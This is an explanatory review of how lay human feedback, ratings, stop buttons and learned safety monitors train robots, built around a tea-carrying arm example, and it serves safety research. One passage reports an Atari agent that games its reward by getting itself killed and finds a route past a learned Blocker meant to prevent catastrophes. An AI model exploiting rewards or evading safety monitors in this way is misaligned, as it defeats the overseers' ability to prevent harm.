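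Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019), in *Near-losses in insurance markets*, did not find the usual effect when real money was at stake. They had 160 people play an 18-round game with an 18-field roulette wheel. One field cost anyone without insurance 18 units of the game's currency, and a stop on either neighbouring field counted as a near-miss. A near-miss made no significant difference to what people privately said the insurance was worth to them. When people traded insurance with each other, buyers were slightly more cautious after a near-miss, offering 0.26 units more on bids that averaged about 2.2.

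Heinrich and colleagues note that the earlier studies used hypothetical scenarios. In their own study, the players also knew the exact odds, so they learned nothing new from a near-miss. A lay rater doesn't know the odds for the tea arm and has to judge the danger from what happens, which is closer to the earlier studies.

The direction of a near-miss may matter too. Heinrich and colleagues cite another roulette experiment, in which people became more cautious when the wheel stopped just before the losing field and less cautious when it stopped just past it. By analogy, a cup that halts just short of a shoulder might alarm people more than one that sweeps past it, but nobody seems to have tested this with robots.

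### How many raters have to object

Raters don't all have to object to the close pass for the robot to learn the slow path. Suppose raters give the fast path 0.2 points more for its speed, and each rater who notices the near-miss takes off 0.5. If a share p of them notice, the fast path's average lead is

lead = 0.2 − 0.5p

The lead is zero at p = 0.4. The fast path wins whenever fewer than 40% of raters notice, however many raters there are.

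Outcome bias makes this harder in two ways. Some raters may notice the gap but forgive it entirely. If 70% notice and half of them forgive it, only 35% take off points, and the fast path wins. Other raters may take off less because nobody got hurt. If the average penalty falls to 0.25, 80% of raters have to apply it. At 0.2 or below, the slow path cannot win even if everyone notices.

In preference comparisons, at least half of the raters have to notice the near-miss for the slow path to win, because those who notice it prefer the slow path and everyone else prefers the fast one. If 45% notice, scores slightly favour the slow path, but a vote favours the fast path by 55 to 45 because it does not record that the people who object feel more strongly.

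### People and robots in a virtual workshop

*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest direct test with robots. Participants wore a virtual reality headset and sorted objects in a simulated workshop for up to 15 minutes. A humanoid robot brought them crates and took the sorted ones to a conveyor belt, crossing paths with two other robots. From time to time, participants answered "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down.

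The question appeared to 21 participants after every third crate the robot took to the belt, while the other 23 opened it whenever they wanted. Coroiu and colleagues had excluded four more people who gave no feedback. The remaining 44 all came from the researchers' own institute, which works on AI safety and security, so they may not have been typical lay raters.

The researchers compared the answers with a questionnaire about perceived safety, which participants filled in once at the end, and with a physical threat score. The score was the highest inverse time-to-collision in the five seconds before the question opened.

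| | Prompted | Self-initiated |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 23 |
| Average ratings per person | 9.22 | 5.24 |
| Positive ratings | 93% | 78% |
| Change in the odds of a thumbs-up per unit of perceived safety | × 1.07 | × 2.9 |
| Change in the odds of a thumbs-up per unit of threat to the person | × 0.89 | × 1.05 |

The last two rows of the table convert the statistical models' coefficients into odds. Self-initiated ratings tracked perceived safety much better than prompted ones. In the self-initiated group, people who had felt less safe gave a larger share of thumbs-down, a link that almost disappeared in the prompted group. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups was 0.13 to 1.9 on the model's scale, which excludes zero.

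The people who chose when to rate also seem to have given more negative ratings in total. Multiplying the averages gives about 1.2 per person, compared with about 0.6 in the prompted group, even though the prompted group answered nearly twice as many questions. The groups did not differ clearly in mental workload or in the time they took to answer.

The result for measured threat is much weaker. The difference between the groups was 0.16, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.35, which includes zero. If people penalise danger, the odds of a thumbs-up should fall as the threat rises. They fell slightly in the prompted group but rose slightly in the self-initiated group. This is the opposite of what we would expect if, as Coroiu and colleagues suggest, self-initiated feedback were more sensitive to safety violations. The prompted group's interval also includes zero, so the experiment provides no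 good evidence that either group marked the robot down for physical danger.

Coroiu and colleagues acknowledge that the design may explain some of this. The prompt appeared just as the robot completed a delivery, which may have encouraged a positive answer. A worrying moment could also have passed well before then. And the robots stopped automatically when they came within a metre of anyone, so the distance was always "sufficient" to prevent a collision.

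The safety stop also means nobody saw anything like a 2 cm pass, so the experiment cannot show how people would rate a real near-miss. It does show that people can give mostly positive ratings to a robot that makes some of them uneasy.

Few other studies could fill the gap. Coroiu and colleagues screened 199 publications and reviewed the 20 in which people's feedback trained a robot and the researchers measured effects on both the person and the robot. One measured perceived safety, one measured trust, and four looked at robot behaviour that affects safety, such as collisions. Satisfaction and mental workload were more common measures, and half the studies were pilots with fewer than 25 participants.

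### Trusting a robot that has already failed

A rater who trusts the robot has another reason to forgive a close pass. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide people through a building and then staged an emergency with artificial smoke and a fire alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot, including the half who had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. In follow-up trials, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

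Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found something similar in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. People identified targets in a simulated drone mission, and a robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they usually changed their minds.

Both experiments measured whether people follow a robot's guidance, and someone who follows a robot may still rate it poorly afterwards. But trust can change how people interpret a near-miss. In the same video, a 2 cm pass looks precise to a rater who assumes the tea arm can sense where the shoulder is, and lucky to one who assumes it can't. A manufacturer that wants accurate ratings should therefore tell people what the arm can and cannot sense.

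### Asking about safety separately

Coroiu and colleagues asked one question about one thing. Many feedback systems ask only which attempt was better, so the rater has to weigh three seconds of speed against a burn that did not happen. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, in *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, tried separating the two. Their method asks whether the first clip is safe, then whether the second one is, and asks for a preference only if both are. The answers become a training label between 0 and 1. For a comparison of the two tea paths, the labels would be:

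| The rater's answers | Label (1 = slow path better) |
|---|---|
| Only the slow path is safe | 1 |
| Both are safe, prefers the slow path | 0.75 |
| Both are safe with no preference, or neither is safe | 0.5 |
| Both are safe, prefers the fast path | 0.25 |
| Only the fast path is safe | 0 |

An objection on grounds of safety therefore moves the label twice as far from the middle as an ordinary preference does. This lowers the number of raters who have to object. Suppose a share p of them call the fast path unsafe, and the rest call both safe and prefer the fast one. The average label is

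p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.75p

A reward model trained on many such answers will rank the slow path higher once this average exceeds 0.5, which happens when more than a third of raters object. A plain vote would require more than half to object. If ordinary preferences counted for less, with labels of 0.6 and 0.4, just over one rater in six would be enough.

Kazantzidis and colleagues tested the method in a simulated car-racing task where driving on the grass counted as unsafe. A person first drove in a learned simulation of the track for about five minutes, visiting unsafe places on purpose. The software cut these drives into short clips, and a person answered 500 questions about pairs of clips. The software then used the resulting reward model to plan the car's route.

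With plain preferences, the car spent about 6% of its time on the grass and scored 2,423 points on average. With the safety questions, it stayed off the grass and scored 2,097, because it slowed down for bends. The safety questions increased the time per comparison from 7.4 to 7.9 seconds.

The method depends on the rater recognising what is unsafe. When Kazantzidis and colleagues corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe, the car still hardly touched the grass. When they corrupted answers about pairs with an unsafe clip, the method partly withstood error rates up to about 10% and then failed, as did the alternatives. The one-in-three calculation for the tea covers a single ranking of two clips, whereas a working policy needs many rankings to be right at once. A second person with the same experience disagreed with the first on only 2% of the safety-critical pairs,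 but a car on grass is much easier to see than a 2 cm gap.

Another weakness is that when a rater calls both a collision and a near-miss unsafe, the pair gets a label of 0.5, so the robot does not learn that the collision was worse. A second version of the method reduces this problem by asking raters for the most serious reason a clip is unsafe and giving each reason its own weight. In the racing game, the reasons were hitting another car, hitting a pothole and driving on the grass. For the tea arm, they could be "it touched me", "it came too close" and "it spilled".

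Giving one hazard less weight can make others more common, however. When Kazantzidis and colleagues slightly reduced the weight on hitting other cars, the car hit more of them, and the collisions often pushed it into potholes. Similarly, a robot whose designer gave "it came too close" a low weight might cause more spills, because startled people knock cups over.

### Asking before the tea arrives

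The racing experiment also suggests that ending clips before the outcome could avoid outcome bias. In the version with other cars, Kazantzidis and colleagues kept ordinary preferences at full weight because these turned out to contain safety information. People tended to reject clips in which the car was heading for an obstacle, even if the clip ended before any collision. They had not seen whether the car would crash, so they judged the clip by where the car was going.

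A developer could do the same with the tea videos by pausing each one when the cup is closest to the person, at 3.0 seconds on the fast path. The rater says whether the arm should be there, then watches the delivery. A separate question at the end can cover whether the tea arrived and how long it took. The set should include videos of slow trips paused at the same stage, since raters might otherwise learn that every pause signals a problem.

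Baron and Hershey's study gives some reason to think an early judgement would last. Many of the students in it remembered what they had said about a case and repeated it when the case came back with a different ending, and 46% of the paired ratings were identical. Aiyer and colleagues also cite a 2016 study by Sezer and others, in which people showed less outcome bias if the researchers drew attention to the decision-maker's intentions before asking for an evaluation. With a robot, the equivalent might be to show the path before the arm moves, so that the rater knows the cup's route past the shoulder was planned.

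The wording of a question can also help raters mark down a near-miss. They are likely to answer yes to "Did the robot keep sufficient distance?" whenever nobody got hurt. "If you had leaned forward, would the cup have hit you?" makes them imagine the harm, which leads them to see a near-failure instead of a success. Dillon and Tinsley's distinction between felt and calculated risk suggests also asking how many out of 100 trips like this one would end in a burn. A lucky escape may distort people's estimates less than their feelings, though nobody has tested either question on people who teach robots.

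The person in the chair will inevitably see the outcome. But on the fast path, the closest pass comes two seconds before the delivery, so a minus pressed in between is a judgement made before the outcome. The software could record whether each press came before or after the tea arrived and give the early ones more weight when it learns about distance. It would then also matter less if people behaved like the trainers in the bowling game, who waited to see how many pins fell.

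## What lay ratings teach well: distance, speed and comfort around people

Much of what a robot has to learn about people involves no hidden danger, such as how close and how fast it may approach, and whether to pass in front of someone or behind them. The person nearby is the authority on these matters. Raters can misjudge whether a grip will hold, but they know whether a robot feels too close at one metre. A robot that stays where people are comfortable will usually stay well clear of them, so lay feedback might also make it physically safer.

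### People who choose distance over speed

De Heuvel, Corral and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Personalized Human-Aware Robot Navigation Using Virtual Reality Demonstrations*, found that lay people did not teach a robot to take short cuts past them, which suggests that quick results were not their main concern. The researchers gave 24 non-experts a virtual reality headset and had them draw on the floor the route a small wheeled robot should take past them, using a trigger on the controller to set its speed. Participants could watch the robot drive each route and redraw it if they disliked the result.

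On average, the routes kept the robot 1.1 metres from the person at the closest point, give or take 0.2 metres. Participants preferred different styles, which would have been hard for a designer to guess. One liked a smooth curve within their field of view, while another wanted the robot to follow the wall.

De Heuvel and colleagues then trained a policy for each person by combining imitation of the drawn routes with reinforcement learning. To keep the policy from favouring speed, as with the fast tea path, they rewarded arrival only in the recorded demonstrations, so that staying close to the drawn routes would earn more reward than saving time.

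Participants rated the personalised robot more comfortable than two standard planners, and less often unpleasantly close (p < 0.001 for each comparison). It took longer routes and kept a greater distance. Everyone saw it last, so the order may have improved its ratings. The study measured distance and comfort but reported no collision rates. The lay teachers supplied only the preferred distance and style. The designers wrote the penalty for collisions and checked every demonstration for contact with the surroundings.

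### Turning ratings into a minimum distance

*Human-Feedback Shield Synthesis for Perceived Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marta, Pek and colleagues, 2022) uses people's ratings to adjust a shield, a component that blocks actions that break a stated rule. For a robot moving among people, the rule is a minimum distance from them. The robot trains under the current rule, people watch and rate examples of its behavior, and the software adjusts the distance and restarts training.

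Pek (2022), in *Correcting learned robot policies with human feedback*, a lecture on the method, explains the adjustment. People choose a grade between "very unsafe" and "very safe". "Fine" supports the present setting, and the other grades shift it towards more or less caution. The software fits a distribution to these answers, draws n values from it, and combines them with its current estimate:

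new variance = 1 / (n/σ² + 1/σ₀²)

new mean = new variance × (m₀/σ₀² + n·x̄/σ²)

Here m₀ is the current distance, σ₀ is its uncertainty, x̄ is the average of the drawn values, and σ is their spread. The process stops when a new round barely changes the estimate.

Suppose the tea arm starts with a minimum distance of 0 and an uncertainty of 10 cm. If five values average 30 cm with a spread of 20 cm, the minimum becomes about 17 cm. A second round with the same answers raises it to 21 cm. The arm can no longer make the 2 cm pass after the first round. Every rating adjusts the same number, so there is no credit assignment problem.

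The method also works with careless raters. In a test with simulated people, the software learned the right limit on how hard a moon lander could use its main engine even when half of the feedback was random, although it took longer. But if everyone watches the tea from the side and grades the 2 cm pass "very safe", the same formula will shrink the minimum distance, and its estimate will become more certain with each rating.

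Marta and colleagues ran two user studies with the navigation task and obtained policies that people perceived as safe. Their main results concern perceived safety, not collisions. In a later thesis, *Towards safe, aligned, and efficient reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Marta (2025) argues that a single reward cannot capture most human goals and develops methods that handle several objectives. For the tea arm, this would mean learning the preferred distance separately from the value of a quick delivery.

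### Comparisons, faces and spoken complaints

Preference comparisons can teach distance too. For *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, Wang, Wang and Min (2022) collected 1,500 choices between pairs of roughly 15-second clips of a simulated robot in a crowd, and provided 500 demonstrations themselves. The ten raters were students or professionals in robotics, so the study does not show what lay raters would choose.

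In a crowd of 15 simulated people, the resulting robot spent 4.8% of its time within 30 cm of someone, compared with 25% to 47% for three robots trained on a hand-written reward. It took 34 seconds per trip, while the others took 33 to 41. In the densest crowd, Wang, Wang and Min's robot also had the best overall record on collisions, timeouts and successful trips.

Part of the advantage in distance may come from the choice of baseline. The hand-written reward penalised closeness only below 20 cm, so robots trained on it had no direct reason to avoid the space between 20 and 30 cm. A better threshold might have removed some of the advantage, but having to choose that threshold well is also a reason to ask people.

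Ten other participants then walked around a physical robot and rated it for comfort and naturalness. This part of the study did not report collisions. People who had spent more than two seconds within 60 cm of the robot clearly preferred the preference-trained version. The rest tended to give every version a middling comfort score, which Wang, Wang and Min attributed to a lack of direct experience. Developers who want to know how close a robot can come before people feel uncomfortable should therefore ask the people it passes.

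Individual feedback can also improve on the average opinion of a crowd. *Learning Socially Appropriate Robo-waiter Behaviours through Real-time User Feedback* describes a humanoid waiter that first learned how to approach customers from crowd-sourced labels. It then adapted to each customer, using either their facial expression or what they told it. The 21 participants rated both adaptive versions as more enjoyable, more sociable and more appropriately positioned than the version that used only the crowd's labels. These ratings measure social quality and don't include a count of bumps or spills.

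A later review, *Affective Computing for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2023), concludes from the waiter study that a robot with a job to do needs explicit feedback about the task as well as facial expressions. This seems sensible, since a customer may smile at the drink while the robot is standing too close. However, the waiter's ratings improved with either kind of feedback.

People can find plenty to criticise in a robot's behaviour. In *Exploring Human Preferences for Adapting Inappropriate Robot Navigation Behaviors* (Zhou, Vroon and Kortuem, 2024), 12 people interacted with a mobile robot indoors and reported 139 instances of inappropriate behaviour, an average of nearly 12 each.

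### Praise that tunes a planner

Lay feedback can also adjust a conventional navigation system that already avoids obstacles. *APPLE* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) did this with a small wheeled robot. The method is meant for people who are unwilling or unable to drive the robot but can tell whether it is doing well.

The underlying planner considers many combinations of speed and turning and predicts where each would take the robot. It then picks the best one by weighing distance to obstacles, progress towards the goal and deviation from the planned route, according to *APPL*, an overview of this family of methods (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2021). An engineer normally has to tune the weights and speed limits for each new place. APPLE instead learns to predict how much praise each setting would earn in the robot's present surroundings, and uses the one with the highest prediction. Like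 TAMER, it ignores future rewards.

In simulation, Wang, Xiao and colleagues replaced the human rater with a formula:

feedback = speed × cos(angle between the robot's heading and the direction of the goal)

A robot that heads straight for its goal at 1 metre per second scores 1 whether it passes 2 cm or 30 cm from an obstacle. The researchers acknowledge that the formula rewards speed even when the robot is about to enter a narrow exit, where a person would expect it to slow down.

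The software trained on 2.5 million of these scores in 250 simulated obstacle courses. In 50 new courses, it generally beat both the planner's default settings and an earlier method, APPLI, which learns from takeovers. Three grades of feedback worked noticeably better than two, but finer grades mostly added little.

For the physical test, one of the researchers followed the robot through an obstacle course for about half an hour and pressed a button when it did badly. The software treated the absence of a press as positive feedback. The researcher was trying to reduce the robot's travel time.

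| Average travel time | Default settings | APPLI | APPLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training course | 143.1 s | 79.8 s | 75.2 s |
| New course | 150.5 s | 86.4 s | 83.9 s |

Both learned versions were much faster than the default. The difference between them is small for five runs each.

The rater in these experiments asked only for speed and contributed nothing to safety. The planner handled the obstacles, and the overview says the method inherits its safety from the planner. *APPLE* reports travel times but no collision counts, so its results do not show whether the faster robot was as safe as the slow one.

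One reason for doubt is that raters' praise also selects the planner's safety margins. The default setting limits the robot to 0.5 metres per second and puts a 30 cm buffer around obstacles on its map. Other settings allow 1.91 metres per second or shrink the buffer to 1 or 2 cm. A small buffer helps in tight spaces, but a rater who likes speed could end up choosing one near people.

The design could still suit the tea arm well if someone with safety training wrote the menu. If every setting kept hot drinks at least 10 cm from people, praise could not teach the arm the 2 cm pass. Raters could still choose a larger distance, and at worst a careless one would choose an inconvenient setting.

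### Harmless movements that frighten people

We can expect comfort to bring safety only if people feel uneasy about real dangers, but they sometimes dislike movements that protect them. *Look Further* (2026) describes a pilot study in which ten people met a delivery robot in a straight corridor. When the robot abruptly avoided them at 2 or 4 metres, they felt less safe, although it was getting out of their way. They preferred a sideways movement, but found it uncomfortably close when the robot reacted at 6 metres, and some found it confusing at 10.

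Sudden stops have a similar effect. One participant in Wang, Wang and Min's physical test said a robot's abrupt halts had made them nervous and annoyed. Some of those halts may have been deliberate, because the researchers had programmed the robot to protect its hardware by stopping whenever it tried to turn more than 90 degrees. If a robot learns from comfort ratings alone, each low mark for an emergency stop teaches it to stop less readily. A developer can prevent this by not letting ratings change the robot's emergency stops.

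Smoothness may matter to people as much as distance. *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026) compared two automatic navigation methods with remote control by a person. Pedestrians found the remote-controlled robots more comfortable, apparently because those robots moved more smoothly. The automatic method that used time-to-collision was more comfortable than the one that used distance, but slower.

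A robot that plans ahead rarely has to swerve, so cautious motion is often smooth, but not always. The tea arm's fast path could be one smooth curve, while the slow path might include a jerky correction to keep its 30 cm distance. A rater asked only about comfort could then prefer the fast path without caring about the three seconds it saves.

### Dangerous movements that do not

The reverse error is more serious. In *Perceived safety during human-robot interaction with an autonomous mobile robot*, Haney, Ammons and Choi (2026) had 56 adults load boxes onto a robot in a virtual warehouse. Each person did the task 18 times, with different robot heights, speeds and paths, and rated their fear from 1 ("never") to 6 ("very much"). The last column of the table, calculated separately, shows how far a robot would travel while braking at 1 metre per second squared.

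| Robot speed | Fear, straight path | Fear, curved path | Braking distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 1.04 | 1.05 | 12.5 cm |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.06 | 1.10 | 50 cm |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.05 | 1.29 | 112.5 cm |

Tripling the robot's speed on the straight path did not make people more afraid, although it would make the braking distance nine times as long. Their fear rose only when the robot was moving fast and came around the end of a shelf. Haney and colleagues think people felt safer on the straight path because they could see the robot better.

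This judgement is partly sound, because a robot in plain view is easier to avoid. But the experiment suggests that ratings reflect how predictable a movement looks, and a predictable robot can still hit someone who steps in front of it. The experiment does not show that people would ignore a heavy robot approaching at 1.5 metres per second, because the participants knew that a virtual robot could not hurt them, and nearly all the ratings were close to the minimum, which left little room for differences.

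Comfort seems to follow physical danger best when people can see how close and how fast something is. Studies of electric scooters have found that pedestrians' comfort correlates with a version of time-to-collision. *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (Jafari, Tsai and Liu, 2026) measured both comfort and physical danger, using the same version of time-to-collision. Ten young men walked towards a robot in a corridor about 3.2 metres wide and rated comfort, smoothness, distance and speed, while sensors recorded their time-to-collision and clearance.

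Steering by time-to-collision improved measured safety. When the robot also predicted the next two seconds of movement, some physical measures improved slightly, but people's ratings did not change significantly. Ten people are too few to rule out a modest effect on ratings. Still, a team that relied on those ratings would have had little reason to keep the prediction, even though it might help in a rarer and more dangerous encounter.

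### How comfort changes with speed and familiarity

A comfortable distance applies only to the conditions in which people chose it. The robot in de Heuvel and colleagues' study drove at no more than 0.25 metres per second. If it braked at 1 metre per second squared, it would stop within about 3 cm, so the preferred distance of 1.1 metres left more than a metre to spare. At 1.5 metres per second, it would need slightly more than 1.1 metres to stop, even if it reacted instantly, so that distance would leave no safety margin.

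Developers can't assume that people will ask for more room as a robot speeds up. Haney and colleagues' review found fairly consistent evidence that people feel safer at larger distances, but the evidence on speed is mixed. In one study, people let a slower robot come closer, while two others found that speed had no effect on the distance people wanted. Differences between the robots and the speeds tested may explain the disagreement. Raters would have to experience several speeds to teach a rule that covers them.

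Familiarity also changes ratings. Over the 18 trials in the virtual warehouse, surprise fell and trust rose, although fear stayed about the same. But the casualties in Pandey and colleagues' mock evacuation felt less safe on their second ride at the same speed.

Some of this adjustment is reasonable, since someone who has watched a robot behave well for a month has some reason to let it pass closer. But the robot's brakes have not improved, so a minimum distance that keeps following the ratings can shrink below the braking distance. A developer could let ratings increase the minimum distance freely but reduce it only to a floor calculated from the robot's speed and brakes.

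### Common sense about objects

The right distance also depends on what the robot is carrying. People know without training that a cup of water should stay further from a laptop than a cereal box, and that a knife needs more room than a spoon. Covering every such case would take a very long list of rules.

Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, extract some of this knowledge from videos of a person moving objects around a table. They asked the person to carry one object safely around another, and recorded seven videos of between 30 seconds and 2 minutes. Software measured the distance between the objects throughout. For each pair of objects, the model estimates a quantity called *viability*, which falls as risk rises:

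viability at distance d = L(d) × P

L(d) is the share of distances in the safe videos that were shorter than d. P is a language model's estimate of the probability that the two objects are safe together regardless of distance. ChatGPT rated about 60,000 pairs of household objects from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe) and gave reasons such as spillage or electrocution.

Suppose the language model gives a cup and a laptop a P of 0.2. In the videos, the cup was within 10 cm of the laptop 5% of the time and within 30 cm 60% of the time. Viability is then 0.01 at 10 cm and 0.12 at 30 cm. A further correction, omitted here, makes the model slightly less cautious at longer distances. The robot's planner required a viability of at least 0.1, so it would carry the cup past the laptop at a little under 30 cm.

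This approach avoids outcome bias because the model learns from how much room a careful person leaves. It also needs no examples of accidents.

Chen and colleagues tested the result on a real arm in 16 experiments. Fourteen people ranked the risk-aware planner's movements by risk against those of two learned policies and a person operating the arm by remote control. They put the planner first in 134 of 224 rankings, the human operator in 62, and the two learned policies in 27 between them. When asked about risk, people favoured visibly cautious movement. But the experiments measured only people's opinions and how closely the movements resembled the human operator's, not spills, contacts or damage.

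Much of the common sense also came from the language model. The videos captured the person's sense of distance for a handful of object pairs, and Chen and colleagues rely mainly on the language model's ratings to extend the method to other objects. An error in those ratings could affect every household that uses the robot, though a resident could correct it by adding a rule.

The distances need adjusting for the robot. A person carrying a cup past a laptop leaves enough room for a human hand, which can feel the cup start to tip and correct it. A robot arm that judges positions to within 3 cm and brakes slowly needs more room than the person in the video did, and someone has to measure how much more.

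## Stop signals, corrections and takeovers

A person can give feedback while the robot is still bringing the tea, by pressing a stop button or by taking hold of the arm and steering it away. Because they don't yet know how the trip would end, they can't excuse the movement on the grounds that it ended well. A stop also identifies a particular moment, which a score at the end does not.

Stopping a robot is also a different kind of judgement from scoring it. A rater might give a slow delivery 6 out of 10, but few people would press a stop button because of it. Software can therefore treat a stop as marking a limit rather than as a penalty to weigh against speed. When Knox trained the robot Nexi, the stop button switched off its learning, so it learned nothing from being stopped. Other researchers have built methods that learn mainly from stops.

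### When people press stop

Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a formula for the probability that a watching person stops a robot:

P(stop) = 1 − exp(−α × D)

D = expected value of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …

Here c₀ is the danger of what the robot is doing now, c₁ the danger of its next step, and so on. The discount factor γ describes how far ahead the person looks. In *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback*, a poster on the same work, Tschiatschek, Poletti and Testolin (2023) call α the supervisor's "worriedness". If the robot is heading for a single hazard with one unit of danger, the formula gives these probabilities:

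| Type of supervisor | At the hazard | 5 steps before | 10 steps before |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1, γ = 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| More worried: α = 3, γ = 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Looks further ahead: α = 1, γ = 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

These are the chances at a single step, and they accumulate as the robot approaches. If the first supervisor decides afresh at every step of a long approach, they have a 98% chance of stopping the robot before it reaches the hazard. About half the time, they stop it at least nine steps before the hazard.

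D depends on what the rater expects the robot to do and what they count as danger. Suppose a rater thinks the tea arm's close pass has a 1 in 50 chance of ending in a scald, and counts only a scald as danger. D is then 0.02 even at the closest point, and the chance of a stop is 2%. If the rater counts the close pass itself as one unit of danger, D is 1 and the chance is 63%. The formula works with either definition of danger, so it doesn't determine whether people will stop a robot for a near-miss.

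Poletti and colleagues tested in simulation whether a robot could infer where hazards were from a supervisor's stops. A simple robot had to reach a goal in an area with five fixed hazards. The standard version learned only to get there quickly. A second version started as a partly trained copy of the first and went through 100 rounds of feedback from a simulated supervisor that followed the formula with α = 1 and γ = 0.8. After each round, it updated its estimate of where the danger lay and subtracted that estimate from its reward. It violated fewer safety constraints than the standard robots and earned about five times as much reward as the best-trained one. Unlike real people, though, the simulated supervisor behaved exactly as the learning software assumed.

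To compare people with the formula, Poletti and colleagues showed 100 volunteers nine videos of the standard robot, each with at most one collision. The volunteers said whether they would stop the robot and, if so, at which time step. For four of the videos, the researchers compared these answers with the formula's predictions at four values of γ between 0.7 and 0.98. The volunteers' median answer was close to at least one prediction for three of these videos. For the remaining one, the second video, the formula did not fit their answers at any of the four values.

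Trying four values makes a good match easier to find, so the survey is better evidence that the formula describes people than that it predicts them. The volunteers also named a time step in a recording, so they did not have to react in time.

### Software that copies a person's blocks

An earlier project went further and trained software to replace the person at the stop button. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched every frame while a system learned three Atari games. The person blocked any action they considered catastrophic, and the software substituted a safe action and penalized the system. After 4.5 hours, the researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it supervised the system from then on.

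The researchers had to invent a catastrophe for each game, which was moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong and shooting the player's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders. With the Blocker supervising, the system learned to play well without causing a single catastrophe. Without supervision, it caused more than ten thousand in each game.

The third game, Road Runner, was harder because the catastrophe, losing a life on the first level, can happen in more varied ways. The Blocker cut deaths fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, but did not eliminate them.

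An earlier version of that Blocker had failed badly in Road Runner, where a player who dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level and can score more points there than on the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the system found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker didn't prevent this, presumably because its training data included too few similar examples. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training frames and retrained it, which reduced deaths by a factor of 20. A tea arm rewarded for speed could similarly find a dangerous route that looks unlike any a person has blocked.

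Saunders and colleagues also tried penalizing catastrophes heavily without blocking them. The catastrophe rate fell but never reached zero. In Pong, the system repeatedly lost what it had learned about the forbidden zone and had to enter it again to relearn. Even after it mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. This is a good reason to keep blocking dangerous actions after a robot seems to have learned to avoid them.

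The cost of supervision depends on how often the system tries something dangerous:

human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per catastrophic attempt × 120 attempts, or about 4.4 hours. It took so little time only because an untrained system attempts catastrophic actions so often. Once the system had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, attempts fell to about one in 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples from a system that started at that rate would take 110 days.

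A home robot would arrive with some training, so the second calculation would apply to its owner. If the tea arm passes too close on one trip in 1,000 and each trip takes 8 seconds, the owner would have to watch for 11 days without a break to see 120 close passes. Saunders and colleagues describe keeping a human constantly ready as "prohibitively expensive" for the algorithms of the time. Two of the researchers did the watching, so the study doesn't show how well lay people would do it. But the task suits lay supervisors because it required only recognising an imminent catastrophe, not skill at the game.

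### A warning system from a few dozen stops

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs far fewer examples. A person watches a robot's attempts, possibly in simulation, and stops each one when it becomes unsafe. The software saves the robot's state at every stop. Later, when the robot is in use, an alarm sounds if its current state is similar enough to a saved one.

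*Conformal prediction*, a statistical method, determines what counts as sufficiently similar. The designer first chooses ε, the share of dangerous runs that the alarm may miss. For each of the N saved states, the software measures the distance to the nearest other saved state. It sorts these N distances and takes number k as the alarm's threshold, where

k = (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up

With 25 stops and ε = 0.2, k is 26 × 0.8 = 20.8, rounded up to 21. The alarm then sounds whenever the robot's state is closer to a saved state than the 21st smallest distance. A new unsafe state from the same source is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 26, so the chance that it falls within the first 21 is 21/26, or about 81%. Feldman and colleagues prove that their threshold triggers the alarm for a new unsafe state with at least this probability.

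If a run reaches a state where the person would have stopped it, the probability that no alarm has sounded by then is guaranteed to be at most ε. This guarantee holds for any robot policy and any similarity measure, even a poor one. It assumes that the saved stops are independent examples of the failures the robot will have in use. The probability is averaged over all the sets of stops the person might have given, so it can be somewhat higher than ε for a particular set.

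A stricter guarantee needs more stops, because the guaranteed miss rate ε cannot be lower than 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of stops. With 25 stops, the lowest miss rate that can be guaranteed is 3.8%. Guaranteeing a rate of 1% takes 99 stops, and 0.1% takes 999.

The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, so an alarm that rang constantly would satisfy it. It also doesn't ensure advance warning, because an alarm at the moment the person would have pressed the button counts as a success.

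Most importantly for lay feedback, the guarantee counts as unsafe only what the person flags. If someone watches the tea arm from the side and never stops the 2 cm pass, a system with a 5% miss rate can miss every such pass and still meet its guarantee. If they stop 60% of close passes, the guarantee covers only 95% of those, or 57% of all close passes. The system may do better in practice if the person's lapses are random, because the passes they miss will resemble the ones they stopped.

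Feldman and colleagues tested the method on simulated drones. One drone's navigation software had no information about the obstacles in a room, and 52% of its flights crashed. An alarm based on 25 crashes, with ε = 0.2, prevented every collision in 50 test flights, though it necessarily went off often. In another test, one of the researchers watched 200 flights by a drone that steers by camera and stopped 45 that seemed about to miss a gate. The average miss rate stayed below the chosen limit.

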